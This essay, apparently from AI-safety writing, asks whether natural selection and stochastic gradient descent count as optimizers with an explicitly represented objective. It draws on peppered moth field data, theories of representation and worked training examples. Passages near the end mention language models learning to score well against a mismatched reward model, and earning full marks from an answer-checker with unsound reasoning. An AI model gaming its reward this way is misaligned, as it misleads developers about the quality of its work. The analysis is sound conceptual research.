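Birch distinguishes four claims that people may be making when they say that natural selection maximizes fitness. Each claim is about either a population's mean fitness or individual organisms, and about either where evolution stops or the direction in which it moves. None of the four implies any of the others.

| Claim | Birch's assessment |
|---|---|
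| A population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum. | This holds in some models with one gene, but often fails with several genes or when fitness depends on gene frequencies. |
| Away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises mean fitness. | This fails in similar models, and Fisher's theorem doesn't rescue it. |
| A population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when every organism has the feasible form that is best for its own fitness. | A long-run version is defensible if mutation can remove genetic obstacles and conditions last long enough. |
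| Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves a population towards that state. | Theory alone gives no reason to expect this, and how often it happens is a question for observation. |

Natural selection does not always raise mean fitness, even when an organism's fitness doesn't depend on what others do. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls and evolution stops far from any peak in mean fitness. This can happen because sex breaks up combinations of genes, so a variant that helped a parent may harm offspring that inherit it alongside different genes.

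The prisoner's dilemma is less of a problem for claims about individuals than for claims about mean fitness. When everyone defects, mean fitness is as low as it can be, but no single animal could do better by cooperating. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning each player's choice is the best response to what the others do.

Sickle-cell anaemia is a harder case for the idea that natural selection follows an objective function. A person with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant resists malaria, and a person with two copies has a serious disease. Suppose that fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. The population then settles where one in nine copies of the gene is the sickle-cell variant. Mean fitness is at its maximum at this point, but only about 20% of people have the fittest combination, one copy of the variant. Roughly 79% lack the protection, and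 slightly more than 1% have the disease.

The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before its final one. On this view the sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop, because a mutation might one day give protection against malaria without the disease, and would then spread. Birch accepts that this supports a long-run claim about individuals. But the claim depends on the right mutation appearing while malaria is still a danger, which theory can't guarantee.

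Grafen has tried to defend a claim about individuals without relying on mutation. As Birch describes it, Grafen takes from economics the optimization programme, which consists of a set of possible forms and a quantity to maximize. He then proves that, under certain assumptions, every organism has the best form in the set if and only if there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on and no form in the set that selection would favour if it appeared. In a later version, organisms can help or harm each other, and the quantity is inclusive fitness instead of the organism's own offspring. Grafen concludes that we should generally expect "something close to fitness maximization".

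Birch thinks this conclusion goes further than the proofs. In a population where everyone carries exactly one copy of the sickle-cell variant, everyone has the best form, so Grafen's conditions hold. But if these people mate at random, only half of their children will have one copy, and the population immediately moves away from the best state. Grafen himself has pointed out such cases and admits they raise doubts about what his results mean. In his companion paper, Birch reads Grafen more charitably, as having found an unusual but consistent definition of equilibrium. Whether evolution tends to reach such equilibria is still an open question.

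Birch concludes that theory hasn't supported the four claims as universal laws, not that they are false. He suggests looking for the special conditions under which selection does maximize fitness, then checking whether they held when a particular trait evolved. The same approach seems right for objectives. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks have something close to a fixed objective function but the lizards don't, so a general answer for all of natural selection would have to leave out one of these cases.

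### Is fitness the target or a measurement?

Some writers on AI safety have a different objection to treating fitness as the objective. They think fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that selection is for the trait itself. The question interests them because of arguments about whether trained AI systems will keep the goals that training was supposed to give them.

Suppose someone breeds moths to be pale. There are 100 moths, of which 36 have two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder likes the look of all 36 moths with two copies, 36 of those with one and 8 of those with none, and lets only these breed. The variant's frequency rises from 60% to 67.5%. Afterwards, a biologist could calculate that 90% of the copies of the pale variant got into the breeding group, compared with 65% of the copies of the dark variant. The pale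 variant had higher fitness, but the breeder was choosing pale moths and wasn't thinking about fitness.

The calculation is the same if birds choose. When soot darkened the trees in parts of industrial England, birds found pale peppered moths more easily, and dark ones became common. When the air became cleaner, pale moths became common again. On this view, natural selection's target changed from dark moths to pale ones, and "fitness" is just a name for whichever trait was spreading at the time.

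The obvious reply is that cause and effect run in opposite directions in the two cases. The breeder's pale moths have high fitness because the breeder already prefers them. In the wild there is no prior preference for a colour. Dark moths spread on sooty trees because they survived and reproduced more, and pale moths later spread for the same reason. The rule "reproduce more than your rivals" stayed fixed while the colour that served it changed. This reply seems right about the moths, since it explains both changes with one rule, whereas a list of targets doesn't explain why the target changed when the trees did.

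But the rule is very abstract. It implies nothing about moths until someone specifies the colour of the trees, the eyesight of the birds and the other moths in the area. It also doesn't specify how long the competition lasts. Suppose good and bad years alternate, and one plant leaves 3 offspring in a good year and 0.2 in a bad one, while another leaves 1.2 and 1.0. The first plant has the higher yearly average (1.6 against 1.1), but over two years its line shrinks to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times its original size, while the other line grows to 1.2 times. Smith and colleagues describe the correct measure for this case, which multiplies fitness across years instead of adding it, but a biologist has to know how the environment varies before choosing it.

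Adding rivals to the rule also means that a candidate no longer has a score of its own, as it would under an ordinary objective function. Among the lizards, orange beats blue, blue beats yellow and yellow beats orange, and no three numbers can be ranked that way. Under this reply, selection still has an objective, but it can score a candidate only in a particular population and environment, and selection itself keeps changing the population.

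Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, is a close parallel. A trick that wins at Go early in training stops working once the copies learn to counter it. However strong the program becomes, its average win rate against its current self is always 50%, much as mean fitness stays at 1 in a population of fixed size. To measure progress, programmers test it against saved older versions, as Lenski's group tests evolved bacteria against their frozen ancestor. Self-play can also cycle among three strategies when each beats one and loses to another, as with the lizards, which is one reason designers sometimes keep old versions among the opponents.

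Hardly anyone would say that a Go program trained by self-play has no objective. The rules for winning stay the same, and only the opponent changes. So anyone who accepts self-play as optimization can't deny that natural selection is optimization just because a population sometimes cycles through the same traits.

However, the rules of Go define which final positions count as wins, whether or not anyone trains a program to play. A programmer who got a sign wrong might reward the program for losing, and could discover the mistake by comparing the code with the rules. This kind of mistake isn't possible in natural selection. Chance can remove a variant that had good prospects, but otherwise spreading consists of leaving more descendants than rivals, so there is no separate standard that variants must meet in order to spread.

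## Is the selection criterion represented inside the system?

Under the strict wording of the search-based definition, natural selection is an optimizer only if something inside it explicitly represents the rule "leave more descendants than your rivals". Hubinger and colleagues don't define "explicitly represented", perhaps because a programmer can usually open a file and point to the loss function. Nobody can inspect a population of moths in the same way, so applying the definition there requires a clearer idea of what to look for.

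### What "explicitly represented" could mean

*Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of representation, which has two conditions. A state must carry information about something, which roughly means that the thing reliably causes the state, and it must have the function of carrying that information. An observer can infer fire from smoke because fire reliably causes smoke, but smoke doesn't represent fire because it has no such function. A smoke alarm's beep does represent fire, because people built the alarm to beep when there is a fire. Learning and natural selection can also give things functions.

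Spitzer combines this account with Dennett's distinction between explicit, implicit and tacit representation. An explicit representation is a physical item stored in a system, which the system can interpret and use. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A tacit representation is built into the way the system works. A pocket calculator answers 4 when someone enters 2 + 2 because its circuits work in a way that conforms to arithmetic, not because it looks up a rule. If it found each answer in a stored table, the table would represent the same sums explicitly.

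A system can follow a rule perfectly without explicitly representing it. Dennett makes a similar point with a chess program. Someone watching it play might say that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This can describe its games accurately and usefully even if no line of its code refers to doing so.

Philosophers disagree about what makes the information in a system explicit. Steiner (2005) contrasts two answers in *Mental Explicitness*. According to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, information is explicit when a distinct physical unit encodes it through its own structure, as a written sentence does. In "When is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990), David Kirsh put more weight on how quickly a system can access and use the information.

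Kirsh thought that people rely too much on written words as a model of explicit representation. A written word has a definite place and a definite meaning, keeps that meaning when moved, and is immediately available to anyone who knows the language. Mental representations might not have all these properties. Availability also comes in degrees. "The fifth root of 3125" and "5" stand for the same number, but most readers have to work out the root, so it is less explicit. For someone who has memorized the powers of five, the difference almost disappears. Kirsh also required that a reader be able to take in an explicit symbol in constant time, meaning a fixed number of steps. One objection is that this would exclude nearly every English sentence.

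Steiner rejects both answers. Brains don't seem to store information in neat, separate symbols, as Fodor's answer requires, and Kirsh's answer blurs the difference between information a system could use and information active in it now. Steiner proposes that a system explicitly represents something when it contains a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. The structure doesn't need sharp physical edges, and its parts can help carry other contents too. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also takes a middle position, keeping a structural requirement but treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

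Most of this disagreement doesn't affect whether natural selection represents its selection criterion, because all of these accounts require something in the system that carries the content. They disagree about how neatly the system must store that content and how easily it must be able to use it. We can therefore ask, of any place where a fitness criterion might be stored, what the supposed representation is about and whether anything uses it to score variants.

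Writers on AI safety who argued about this definition arrived at a more practical test, which is whether someone can find the criterion in the system and edit it to change the result. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its training software contains the conditions for checkmate, which a programmer can find and change. If stalemating the opponent also counted as a win, the same training procedure would produce a different player. The route planner passed this test when a programmer replaced minutes with kilometres.

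A system should pass the edit test only if someone can change its objective by editing the part that represents it, while leaving the search unchanged. A different result isn't enough, because a change to almost anything can affect the result. If a road closes, the route planner will recommend a different route, but its objective is still the shortest travel time. Moving a boulder can also redirect a stream, although the boulder doesn't represent anything.

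### What happened to the peppered moths

The peppered moth is a good case for these tests because biologists have watched the selection happen. *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* recounts that Bernard Kettlewell, in experiments in the 1950s, found strong selection against pale moths in polluted woods and against dark moths in clean ones.

By the 1990s, however, many biologists doubted that birds were responsible. Some earlier experiments had used dead moths pinned to tree trunks, and others had released far more moths than a wood would normally contain. Critics also argued that wild moths rarely rest on trunks. The biologist Michael Majerus designed a large experiment to answer these criticisms, but died in 2009 before publishing it. Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed the results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012).

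Majerus worked in a one-hectare garden near Cambridge. Each night he put one moth into each of twelve netting sleeves around randomly chosen branches, then removed the sleeves before dawn. He assumed that predators had eaten any moth missing four hours after sunrise, because these moths rarely fly by day unless something disturbs them. Through binoculars, he saw birds of nine species, including robins, blackbirds and magpies, eat about a quarter of the missing moths. Over six years he released 4,864 moths, with dark and pale ones in roughly the proportions found nearby.

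Across all years, 963 of the 4,522 pale moths disappeared (21.3%), compared with 100 of the 342 dark moths (29.2%). The chance of surviving the day was therefore 78.7% for a pale moth and 70.8% for a dark moth, a dark-to-pale ratio of about 0.90. The selection coefficient is 1 minus this ratio, or about 0.10 per day. Cook and colleagues fitted a model that allows predation to vary from year to year and got 0.091, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.028 to 0.157. During the same period, dark moths fell from 12% of the wild moths caught nearby to 1%.

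Cook and colleagues calculated the number 0.091 years after the birds ate the moths, and a mistake in their arithmetic wouldn't have changed which moths were eaten. The number summarizes many separate events in which a bird either noticed a moth or didn't, and nothing in the garden represented it. In 2006 the difference ran slightly the other way, with 6 of 34 dark moths disappearing (17.6%) and 145 of 774 pale ones (18.7%). This was probably chance, since 34 is a small sample, but the birds had no figure they could have used to correct it.

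A bird's brain may well represent a moth on a branch without representing the criterion by which moths survive. The bird is looking for moths to eat, and the moths that survive are often the ones it fails to notice. It can't judge each moth by how hard it is to see, because it would have to see the moth first. Breeders and choosy mates are different, because their represented preferences determine which individuals reproduce.

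### Bark, soot and birds' eyesight

The physical environment is the most natural place to look for the criterion, since the colour of the trees affected which moths survived. By Dretske's account, though, the soot on the trees doesn't represent the criterion, because it doesn't have the function of carrying information about it. Soot carries information only in the weak sense, as smoke does about fire. Someone who found black tree trunks could infer nearby factories and predict that dark moths would do well.

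Soot also has nothing like the definite meaning of a word. The same soot hides dark moths, exposes pale ones, and makes little difference to an owl hunting mice. The selection criterion for moths also depends on their wings, the birds' eyesight and where the moths rest. Of the 135 wild moths Majerus found while climbing trees to set up his experiment, 52% were on side branches, 35% on trunks (mostly on the north side) and 13% under or among twigs. If the moths rested elsewhere, their chances of survival could change even if the trees and birds stayed the same. No distinct part of the environment contains the criterion, because it results from all these things together.

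Nothing in the environment uses a representation of the selection criterion either. Light from a moth's wing and the surrounding bark reaches a bird's eye, and the bird attacks or flies on. This can happen without anything comparing the moth with a rule for what a successful moth should be.

### The genome as a record of past environments

The genome is a more promising place to look, because it stores information that cells use. Richard Dawkins has called it a "genetic book of the dead" because it describes the worlds in which an animal's ancestors survived. A zoologist who knew nothing about the Arctic might work out from a polar bear's genes that its ancestors lived somewhere cold.

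Some philosophers and biologists think the genome literally carries information about past environments. Maynard Smith defended a version of this idea in 2000. A gene for thick fur is common in bears because bears with thick fur survived cold winters, so the gene carries information about the cold. Smoke carries information about fire too, but no process preserves smoke because of what it indicates. Natural selection kept the gene because its effects suited the cold, which arguably gives it the function of carrying that information. On this argument, the gene also has a reader, because cells read it as they build the bear.

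Sceptics can accept this history and still doubt the conclusion. Selection may have given the gene the function of producing thick fur rather than describing the weather, which would make it more like an instruction than a record. If causal influence were enough for information, many other things would carry information too. The temperature of a crocodile's nest influences whether the eggs hatch as males or females, but few people would say that the nest contains a message about sex.

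The peppered moth's DNA contains a record of selection in at least one sense. Cook and colleagues cite evidence from the DNA around the colour gene that the dark variant arose from a single mutation and spread rapidly. Geneticists can infer this history by comparing the DNA of many moths, which neither the moths nor the birds do.

Even if the genome is a record of past environments, that doesn't show that it contains the selection criterion. A dark moth in Majerus's garden carried a variant that had spread when trees were sooty. If its genome recorded anything, it recorded sooty trees, but the trees were clean when a bird ate the moth. A moth could match its genetic record and still be eaten, so the record left by earlier selection wasn't the criterion being applied.

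A moth's cells use the colour gene to make its wings dark before it meets a bird, not to judge how well those wings match a branch. Editing the gene therefore changes the candidate but not the test, just as proposing another route doesn't change how the planner adds up minutes. Editing the genes that affect birds' eyesight would change the test, but those genes help build eyes and don't represent a standard for good moths either.

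Cells do contain one mechanism that resembles checking against a stored standard. When a cell copies its DNA, enzymes compare the new letters with the old strand and remove most of the mismatches. But the old strand is a standard for accurate copying, not fitness, so the enzymes remove a helpful mutation as readily as a harmful one. To represent fitness in the same way, an organism or its surroundings would need to contain a model of success, and something would have to compare variants with it. Biologists know of nothing like that for fitness as a whole.

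### Gene frequencies

The selection criterion might also be stored in the frequencies of gene variants in a population, because selection changes them in every generation. A moth is dark if it has one or two copies of the dark variant. If moths mate at random, and we ignore the less common intermediate forms, then about 6% of the gene copies are the dark variant when 12% of moths are dark, and about 0.5% when 1% are dark. A biologist who saw both figures could tell that something had been removing the dark variant.

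A variant's frequency at a single time isn't enough to determine whether selection favours it. The dark variant of the peppered moth passed through 6% on its way up in the nineteenth century, when soot favoured it, and again on its way down, when selection favoured pale moths. A variant can also be at 6% by chance, with no selection for or against it.

Two successive frequencies are more informative. In the example of types A and B, the ratio of A to B went from 1 to 1.1 in one generation, which gives their relative fitness exactly. But the population keeps no record of the old ratio after the parents die. Biologists can calculate relative fitness because they wrote the old ratio down or froze some of the population, as Lenski's group did.

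Gene frequencies can also affect fitness. In the hawk–dove game, adding hawks to the population changes how well each type does, but no animal has to count the hawks or use the count to score a rival. When fitnesses are fixed, gene frequencies don't affect the selection criterion. They only show how far the search has got, as in a hill-climbing program, whose current position is distinct from its objective.

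### Where the system ends

Some critics raise a more basic objection, that no separate thing called evolution does the optimizing. "Evolution" is a name for changes in a population. An engineer who designs a bottle cap is a separate system from the cap, but natural selection has no equivalent of the engineer. Anyone who says that the evolving system optimizes itself has to identify that system, which might be the environment, all carbon-based life, or even all the matter on the Earth's surface.

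This objection is weak by itself. The definition requires a system to search, but doesn't require it to be separate from the things it improves. A computer search can run on thousands of machines without any one of them controlling it, and ecologists often study a wood and its inhabitants as a single system. But the objection does raise a problem for the definition, because an objective can't be inside a system that has no clear boundary.

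If the system is only the population of moths, the birds, bark and soot are outside it. Their effects reach the moths, but the moths' genomes and frequencies don't contain the criterion, so the representation condition fails. The search condition already gave a reason to include the surroundings, so suppose the system is the whole garden, including its weather.

Everything that causes one moth to survive and another to die is now inside the system, but the system doesn't necessarily represent a selection criterion, because causing an outcome isn't the same as representing a standard. A low doorway determines which people have to stoop, but it doesn't represent a rule about height. A line painted on a board at a fairground may similarly determine which children can go on a ride, but it does represent a standard, because someone painted it to mark the minimum height and an attendant compares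 each child with it. Moving the system's boundary to include the whole house wouldn't make the doorway represent a rule.

The larger system also contains many selection criteria. In a garden, a robin's failure to find a moth is bad by the criterion for robins but good by the one for moths, and lichens and spiders face other criteria. Anyone who calls the whole garden one optimizer has to explain which criterion is its objective, or accept that it has many objectives, some of them opposed.

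Under the search-based definition, the representation of the objective has to guide the search, not just exist somewhere in the system. If we counted Cook and colleagues as part of the system, it would contain an explicit representation of the strength of selection against dark moths, in their published coefficient. But nobody used that coefficient to decide which moths lived, and erasing every copy of the paper would have no effect on the moths that Majerus released. By contrast, when Taufeeque and colleagues erased the path channels in the Sokoban network, the network solved far fewer levels.

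### Could the environment itself be the standard?

A defender of the 2019 paper might reply that natural selection doesn't need a description of the standard, because the environment is the standard. Rodney Brooks's robots, which Spitzer discusses, work a little like this. Earlier robots built an internal model of their surroundings and reasoned about it before acting. Brooks gave his robots several layers of control that react to the world more directly, and they coped better with ordinary, untidy places. He didn't want to call their contents representations, but Spitzer argues that the robots' design tacitly represents how to get around. The garden may likewise tacitly represent how to be a successful moth.

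The return of pale moths after the Clean Air Acts of the 1950s gives this reply some support. People changed one part of the environment, and the direction of selection reversed, while mutation, inheritance and predation by birds continued much as before. This looks a lot like switching a route planner's objective from minutes to kilometres and leaving the rest of the planner alone.

Cleaner air changed only which colour of moth left more descendants, much as a road closure changes only which route is best. Adding soot, paint or birds couldn't reverse the selection criterion itself, because it isn't represented anywhere in the wood where someone could edit it.

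The defender could answer that the criterion was more specific, perhaps "match the bark", and that people did change it. They did, but only as a builder who raises a doorway changes who has to stoop. The bark made some moths easier to see, but it didn't represent a rule that moths should match it. An edit can change a selection criterion that nothing represents, so passing the edit test in this loose way isn't enough to show that the criterion is represented.

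Tacit representation may be easier to find in nature. Spitzer's example is the female cricket, which finds a singing male of her own species without mapping her surroundings. A tube in her body transmits sound at the right frequency, and each burst of song makes her turn and take a few steps toward the source. Spitzer counts this as a tacit representation of how to find a mate, because natural selection presumably favoured it for doing that. Such a representation doesn't need an engineer. A cricket that kept walking toward the wrong species would be malfunctioning, just as a calculator that answered 5 to 2 + 2 would be.

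Nothing seems to count as a fault in how a garden selects moths. If the birds had eaten more of the pale moths, selection would have favoured dark ones, and the garden wouldn't have been malfunctioning. The function of the birds' eyes is to help birds find food and avoid danger, not to improve the moths' camouflage. Because the garden has no function of applying the criterion, it doesn't meet Spitzer's conditions even for tacit representation.

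On a looser idea of tacit representation that doesn't require a function, the garden might satisfy the glossary's wording, which mentions only an internally represented objective, but so would the low doorway. The word "explicitly" in the introduction still rules out the garden, since even the calculator, which people designed to do arithmetic, doesn't explicitly represent the rules it follows.

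## Does stochastic gradient descent meet the definition?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) easily meets the search-based definition's requirement for an explicit objective, at least in ordinary training, because a programmer wrote the selection criterion down as the loss function. In a garden, it is hard to say where that criterion could be. The search requirement is harder to settle, because the way SGD uses the loss function is not much like comparing candidates.

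### One step of training

In each step, the program runs the model on some data, computes the loss, computes the gradient of the loss, and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on reinforcement learning with sample code, gives the same order for the PyTorch software library, except that the program first clears the gradients from the previous step.

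Suppose the model is y = *w*x, with a single parameter *w* that starts at 1. The only data point is x = 2, y = 6, and the loss is half the squared error.

1. The model outputs 1 × 2 = 2, so the error is 2 − 6 = −4.
2. The loss is ½ × (−4)² = 8.
3. The derivative of ½(*w*x − y)² with respect to *w* is (*w*x − y) × x, so the gradient is −4 × 2 = −8.
4. With a step size of 0.1, the new *w* is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8.

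The model now outputs 3.6 and the loss is 2.88. Every further step removes 40% of the remaining error, and *w* approaches 3.

The loss and the gradient both have size 8 here by coincidence. The update uses the error and the input, not the loss value of 8. If the programmer added 100 to the loss function, the loss would start at 108, but *w* would still move to 1.8, because adding a constant doesn't change the slope. The loss value is mostly useful to people monitoring training.

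The loss function itself still matters, because the software derives the gradient from the loss function's code. Suppose three data points all have x = 1, with y values of 1, 2 and 9. With half the squared error as the loss, SGD moves *w* towards the mean, 4. If the programmer replaces it with the absolute error, the same procedure moves *w* towards the median, 2. This is the same kind of edit as changing a route planner's objective from minutes to kilometres, and SGD passes the test just as clearly.

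A programmer could also differentiate the loss on paper and write only the resulting update into the program, so that each step adds 0.1 × x × (y − *w*x) to *w*. No line of this code would give the loss, but *w* would go through exactly the same values as in the first program. On the strict wording, only the first program represents its objective explicitly.

### Does moving downhill count as search?

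When *w* moves from 1 to 1.8, the program hasn't compared 1.8 with 1 or any other value. It computes a loss for 1.8 only at the next step, after 1.8 has replaced 1, and it has no rule for going back. With a step size of 0.6, *w* would jump from 1 to 5.8 and the loss would rise from 8 to 15.68. A program that tested candidates before keeping them would reject that jump, but plain SGD keeps it, and the next step makes the error even larger.

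Because SGD samples the data, some of its steps will normally raise the total loss, even when the step size is sensible. Suppose a second data point has x = 1 and y = 1. The total loss on both points is lowest at *w* = 2.6, where it is 1.6. If SGD starts there and draws only the second point, it moves *w* to 2.44, and the total loss rises to about 1.66.

Hubinger and colleagues count training by gradient descent as optimization anyway, partly on the grounds that learning algorithms "improve the parameters with respect to some objective". They later classify both gradient descent and genetic algorithms as local search. But improvement is a weaker condition than search. A carpenter who planes a door until it fits has improved it, perhaps without ever considering a different door.

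The best argument that SGD searches is that a gradient contains information about alternatives. In the example, a gradient of −8 implies that raising *w* by 0.01 will lower the loss by about 0.08 (the actual drop is 0.0798). For a network with a billion parameters, a single gradient predicts the effect of every small change, including changes to many parameters at once. The program then moves in the direction with the steepest predicted fall. In effect, it ranks all nearby candidates without running any of them, much as a route planner ranks routes that nobody has driven.

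This also makes gradient descent hard to place in the scheme of *Optimisation*, which lists gradient descent on Atari games as selective rather than predictive, alongside bacteria that develop resistance to antibiotics. But bacteria have nothing like a gradient to guide them toward helpful mutations.

A heater shows the difficulty with counting every such process as a search. Suppose each unit of power keeps a room 2 degrees warmer than the air outside, and the target is 6 degrees warmer. At regular intervals, a controller raises the power by 0.2 units for each degree the room is too cold. If the power starts at 1, the room is 4 degrees too cold, so the controller raises the power to 1.8. The arithmetic is the same as in the training example, with power in place of *w*, but few people would say that the heater is searching through a space of power settings.

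*Selection vs Control* distinguishes SGD from thermostats by describing local search as a selection process containing a controller that steers towards the next candidate to try. This seems right about SGD, since a single step looks like control and a whole training run looks more like selection.

Local improvement should probably count as search, because otherwise the definition would exclude most learning algorithms. But if it counts, the search condition does little to distinguish SGD from the heater, and the distinction depends mostly on the represented objective. The usual training program contains a rule that scores any value of *w*. The heater stores a target temperature and a correction to make, but no rule for scoring power settings. By this standard, a training program with a handwritten update is closer to the heater.

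### Which system contains the loss?

The loss function is in the training program, not in the network. In the example, the trained model is the number 3 and an instruction to multiply by it. A company could copy these to a phone and delete the loss function, the data and the rest of the training program, and the model would still turn 2 into 6. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about learned algorithms in general, whose outputs no longer depend on the base objective after training. So the fact that SGD trained a network does not show that the network tries to minimize its loss. A network may contain its own objective, as the Sokoban network arguably does, but showing this requires separate evidence.

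The training program also has to include the data. The loss code requires only that the outputs match the labels, so the labels determine what counts as a match. If someone changed the label in the example from 6 to 4, *w* would go to 2 instead of 3 with the same code. It is easy enough to draw a boundary around the code and the data here, because the code, labels and parameters are all files that the training program reads, whereas there was no such obvious boundary for the moths, bark and birds.

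### When nobody computes the objective

The loss in the example measures what the programmer wants, or something close to it, but the loss in reinforcement learning often doesn't. In reinforcement learning, the network is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one run through the task, such as one game, and its return is the total reward. Hubinger and colleagues say that the base objective in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return, which is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by their probabilities.

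Call the policy's parameters θ, an episode τ, its probability P(τ) and its return R(τ). The expected return is

J = sum over all τ of P(τ) × R(τ).

A small change in θ makes some episodes more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't change the return of any given episode. The gradient of J is therefore the same sum with the gradient of P(τ) in place of P(τ). A program can't add this up directly, because even a short game has far too many possible episodes. But the gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P, so the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P. Substituting this gives

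gradient of J = sum over all τ of P(τ) × R(τ) × gradient of log P(τ).

This is an average over episodes, so the program can estimate it by playing some episodes and averaging the results. The probability of an episode is a product of the probabilities of its starting point, of the environment's responses and of the policy's own choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's choices depend on θ, so the other terms disappear. What remains is

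gradient of J = average of [R(τ) × sum over steps of the gradient of log π(action | situation)],

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took. The program never needs a formula for how the environment works.

Suppose a program presses one of two buttons. Button A gives a reward of 3 and button B a reward of 1, but the program doesn't contain these values. It presses A with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so *p* is ½ and the expected return is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − *p* = 0.5 for A and −*p* = −0.5 for B. The program estimates the gradient of the expected return by multiplying the reward it receives by the gradient for the button it pressed, which gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for A and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 for B. The two presses are equally likely, so the estimates average 0.5, which is the correct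 gradient of the expected return.

The program adjusts θ after receiving a reward of 3 or 1, without ever computing the expected return of 2. With a step size of 0.1, pressing A raises the probability of A to about 53.7%, and pressing B lowers it to about 48.8%. Pressing B therefore makes B more likely, even though it is the worse button, because its reward is positive. Training still favours A on average, because A's larger reward changes θ more.

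Code for this method usually does contain something called a loss, which is the return times the negative log-probability of the action. OpenAI warns that it isn't a loss in the usual sense, because it doesn't measure performance. Its gradient is right at the current parameters, on data the current policy has just produced, but after the first step the loss has no connection to performance. In the button example, this loss is about 2.08 after pressing A and 0.69 after pressing B, so the worse outcome has the lower loss. If the program kept lowering the loss from a single press of B, it would learn to press B every time. The loss would fall towards 0, and the expected return would fall from 2 to 1.

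Practical versions usually subtract a baseline from the return, most commonly an estimate of the policy's expected return from its present situation. With a baseline of 2 in the button example, A counts as +1 and B as −1. Both presses then give an estimate of 0.5, so the program raises the probability of A either way. OpenAI's chapter shows that subtracting such a baseline never changes the average gradient, only the noise. Programs with this kind of baseline do estimate something like the expected return, but they use it to steady the updates, not to decide between policies. Removing it would slow training without changing the objective.

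So expected return can be the objective of a training program that neither computes it nor contains code for it. Under the distinction Spitzer takes from Dennett, this objective may be implicit, because it follows from the reward rule and from how the program samples episodes and updates the policy. The reward rule might still be explicit, depending on where the rewards come from.

### Where the rewards come from

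In a simulated game, the rewards come from the game's code, so a programmer can edit a rule such as "1 point for a win" as easily as AlphaZero's conditions for checkmate. If the system includes the simulator as well as the learning code, it contains an explicit rule for each reward, but not for the average reward. When a robot learns to walk in a real room, the floor and its motors determine how far it gets, but a line of code still converts that distance into reward.

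Live human ratings are a harder case. Suppose a person scores each of a language model's answers from 1 to 10, and the program uses the scores as rewards. The computer stores the scores but has no rule for producing them, so the criterion is outside the system unless the system includes the rater. If it does, the criterion is in the rater's judgement, and whether it is explicit depends on the rater. A rater who checks each answer against a written list of requirements is applying an explicit standard, but one who just likes some answers more than others may not be able to say why.

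The criterion can also change as the model changes. A rater who has read a hundred answers full of technical terms may start to prefer plain ones, and may find plain ones childish after reading a hundred of them. Training could then alternate between the two styles, much as the lizards' throat colours cycle, even though the learning code is ordinary gradient descent.

Asking people about every answer is slow, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score. In the usual method, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer. If the scores are 2 and 1, that chance is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The developers then train the language model to get high scores from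 the reward model.

Training a reward model moves the criterion from the raters into a file. If the raters later change their minds, the training stays the same until someone collects new comparisons and updates the reward model. Where the reward model's scores don't match what people like, the language model learns to produce answers that score well anyway. The reward model is a distinct part of the system whose function is to score answers, and a programmer can replace it without changing the rest of the code. But no one can read its standard from its parameters the way one can read "1 point for a win". It counts as explicit if the program only needs to be able to get a score from it immediately, but it may not if a person must also be able to see what it scores highly.

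The criterion is readable again when training uses automatic answer-checkers. Developers relied on them heavily in 2025 and 2026 to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. For a mathematics problem, the checker compares the final answer with a stored one, and for a programming task, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used both kinds of check for its R1 model in 2025. The criterion is in the checker's code, the answer key and the tests, and anyone with access can edit it. If the key lists 8 when the right answer is 7, the checker rewards the model for answering 8.

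The checker represents the criterion "the final answer matches the key", so a model can get full marks with unsound reasoning, for example by making two mistakes that cancel out. The criterion is still explicit, because the definition requires the system to represent the objective it actually uses, even if its developers had a different one in mind.

Many programs that train with answer-checkers also compare alternatives, which SGD seemed not to do. They generate several answers to the same problem and score each one. If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting it gives each right answer 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and the update makes the right ones more likely. But all eight answers come from the same network, and the base optimizer is supposed to search a space of networks. The program still moves from one network to the next without testing any alternative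 networks.

### Random mutation on the same path

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that under certain conditions gradient descent follows the same path, on average, as a program that changes a network at random and keeps the changes that help. The program adds a small random number to every parameter of the network, drawing each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It then computes the loss again, keeps the new network if the loss hasn't risen, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

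In the one-parameter example, tiny mutations from *w* = 1 lower the loss if they raise *w* and increase it otherwise. The program therefore keeps only the mutations that raise *w*, which are about half of the total. This moves *w* in the same direction as gradient descent, by an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per mutation tried, including those rejected.

With many parameters, we can split each mutation into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. If the mutation is small enough, only the part along the gradient affects the loss, so only that part determines whether the program keeps the mutation. The sideways parts of the kept mutations are as likely to go one way as the other, so they cancel out on average. The average movement therefore points down the gradient. Its length doesn't depend on how steep the slope is, so the process matches a version of gradient descent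 that divides the gradient by its size.

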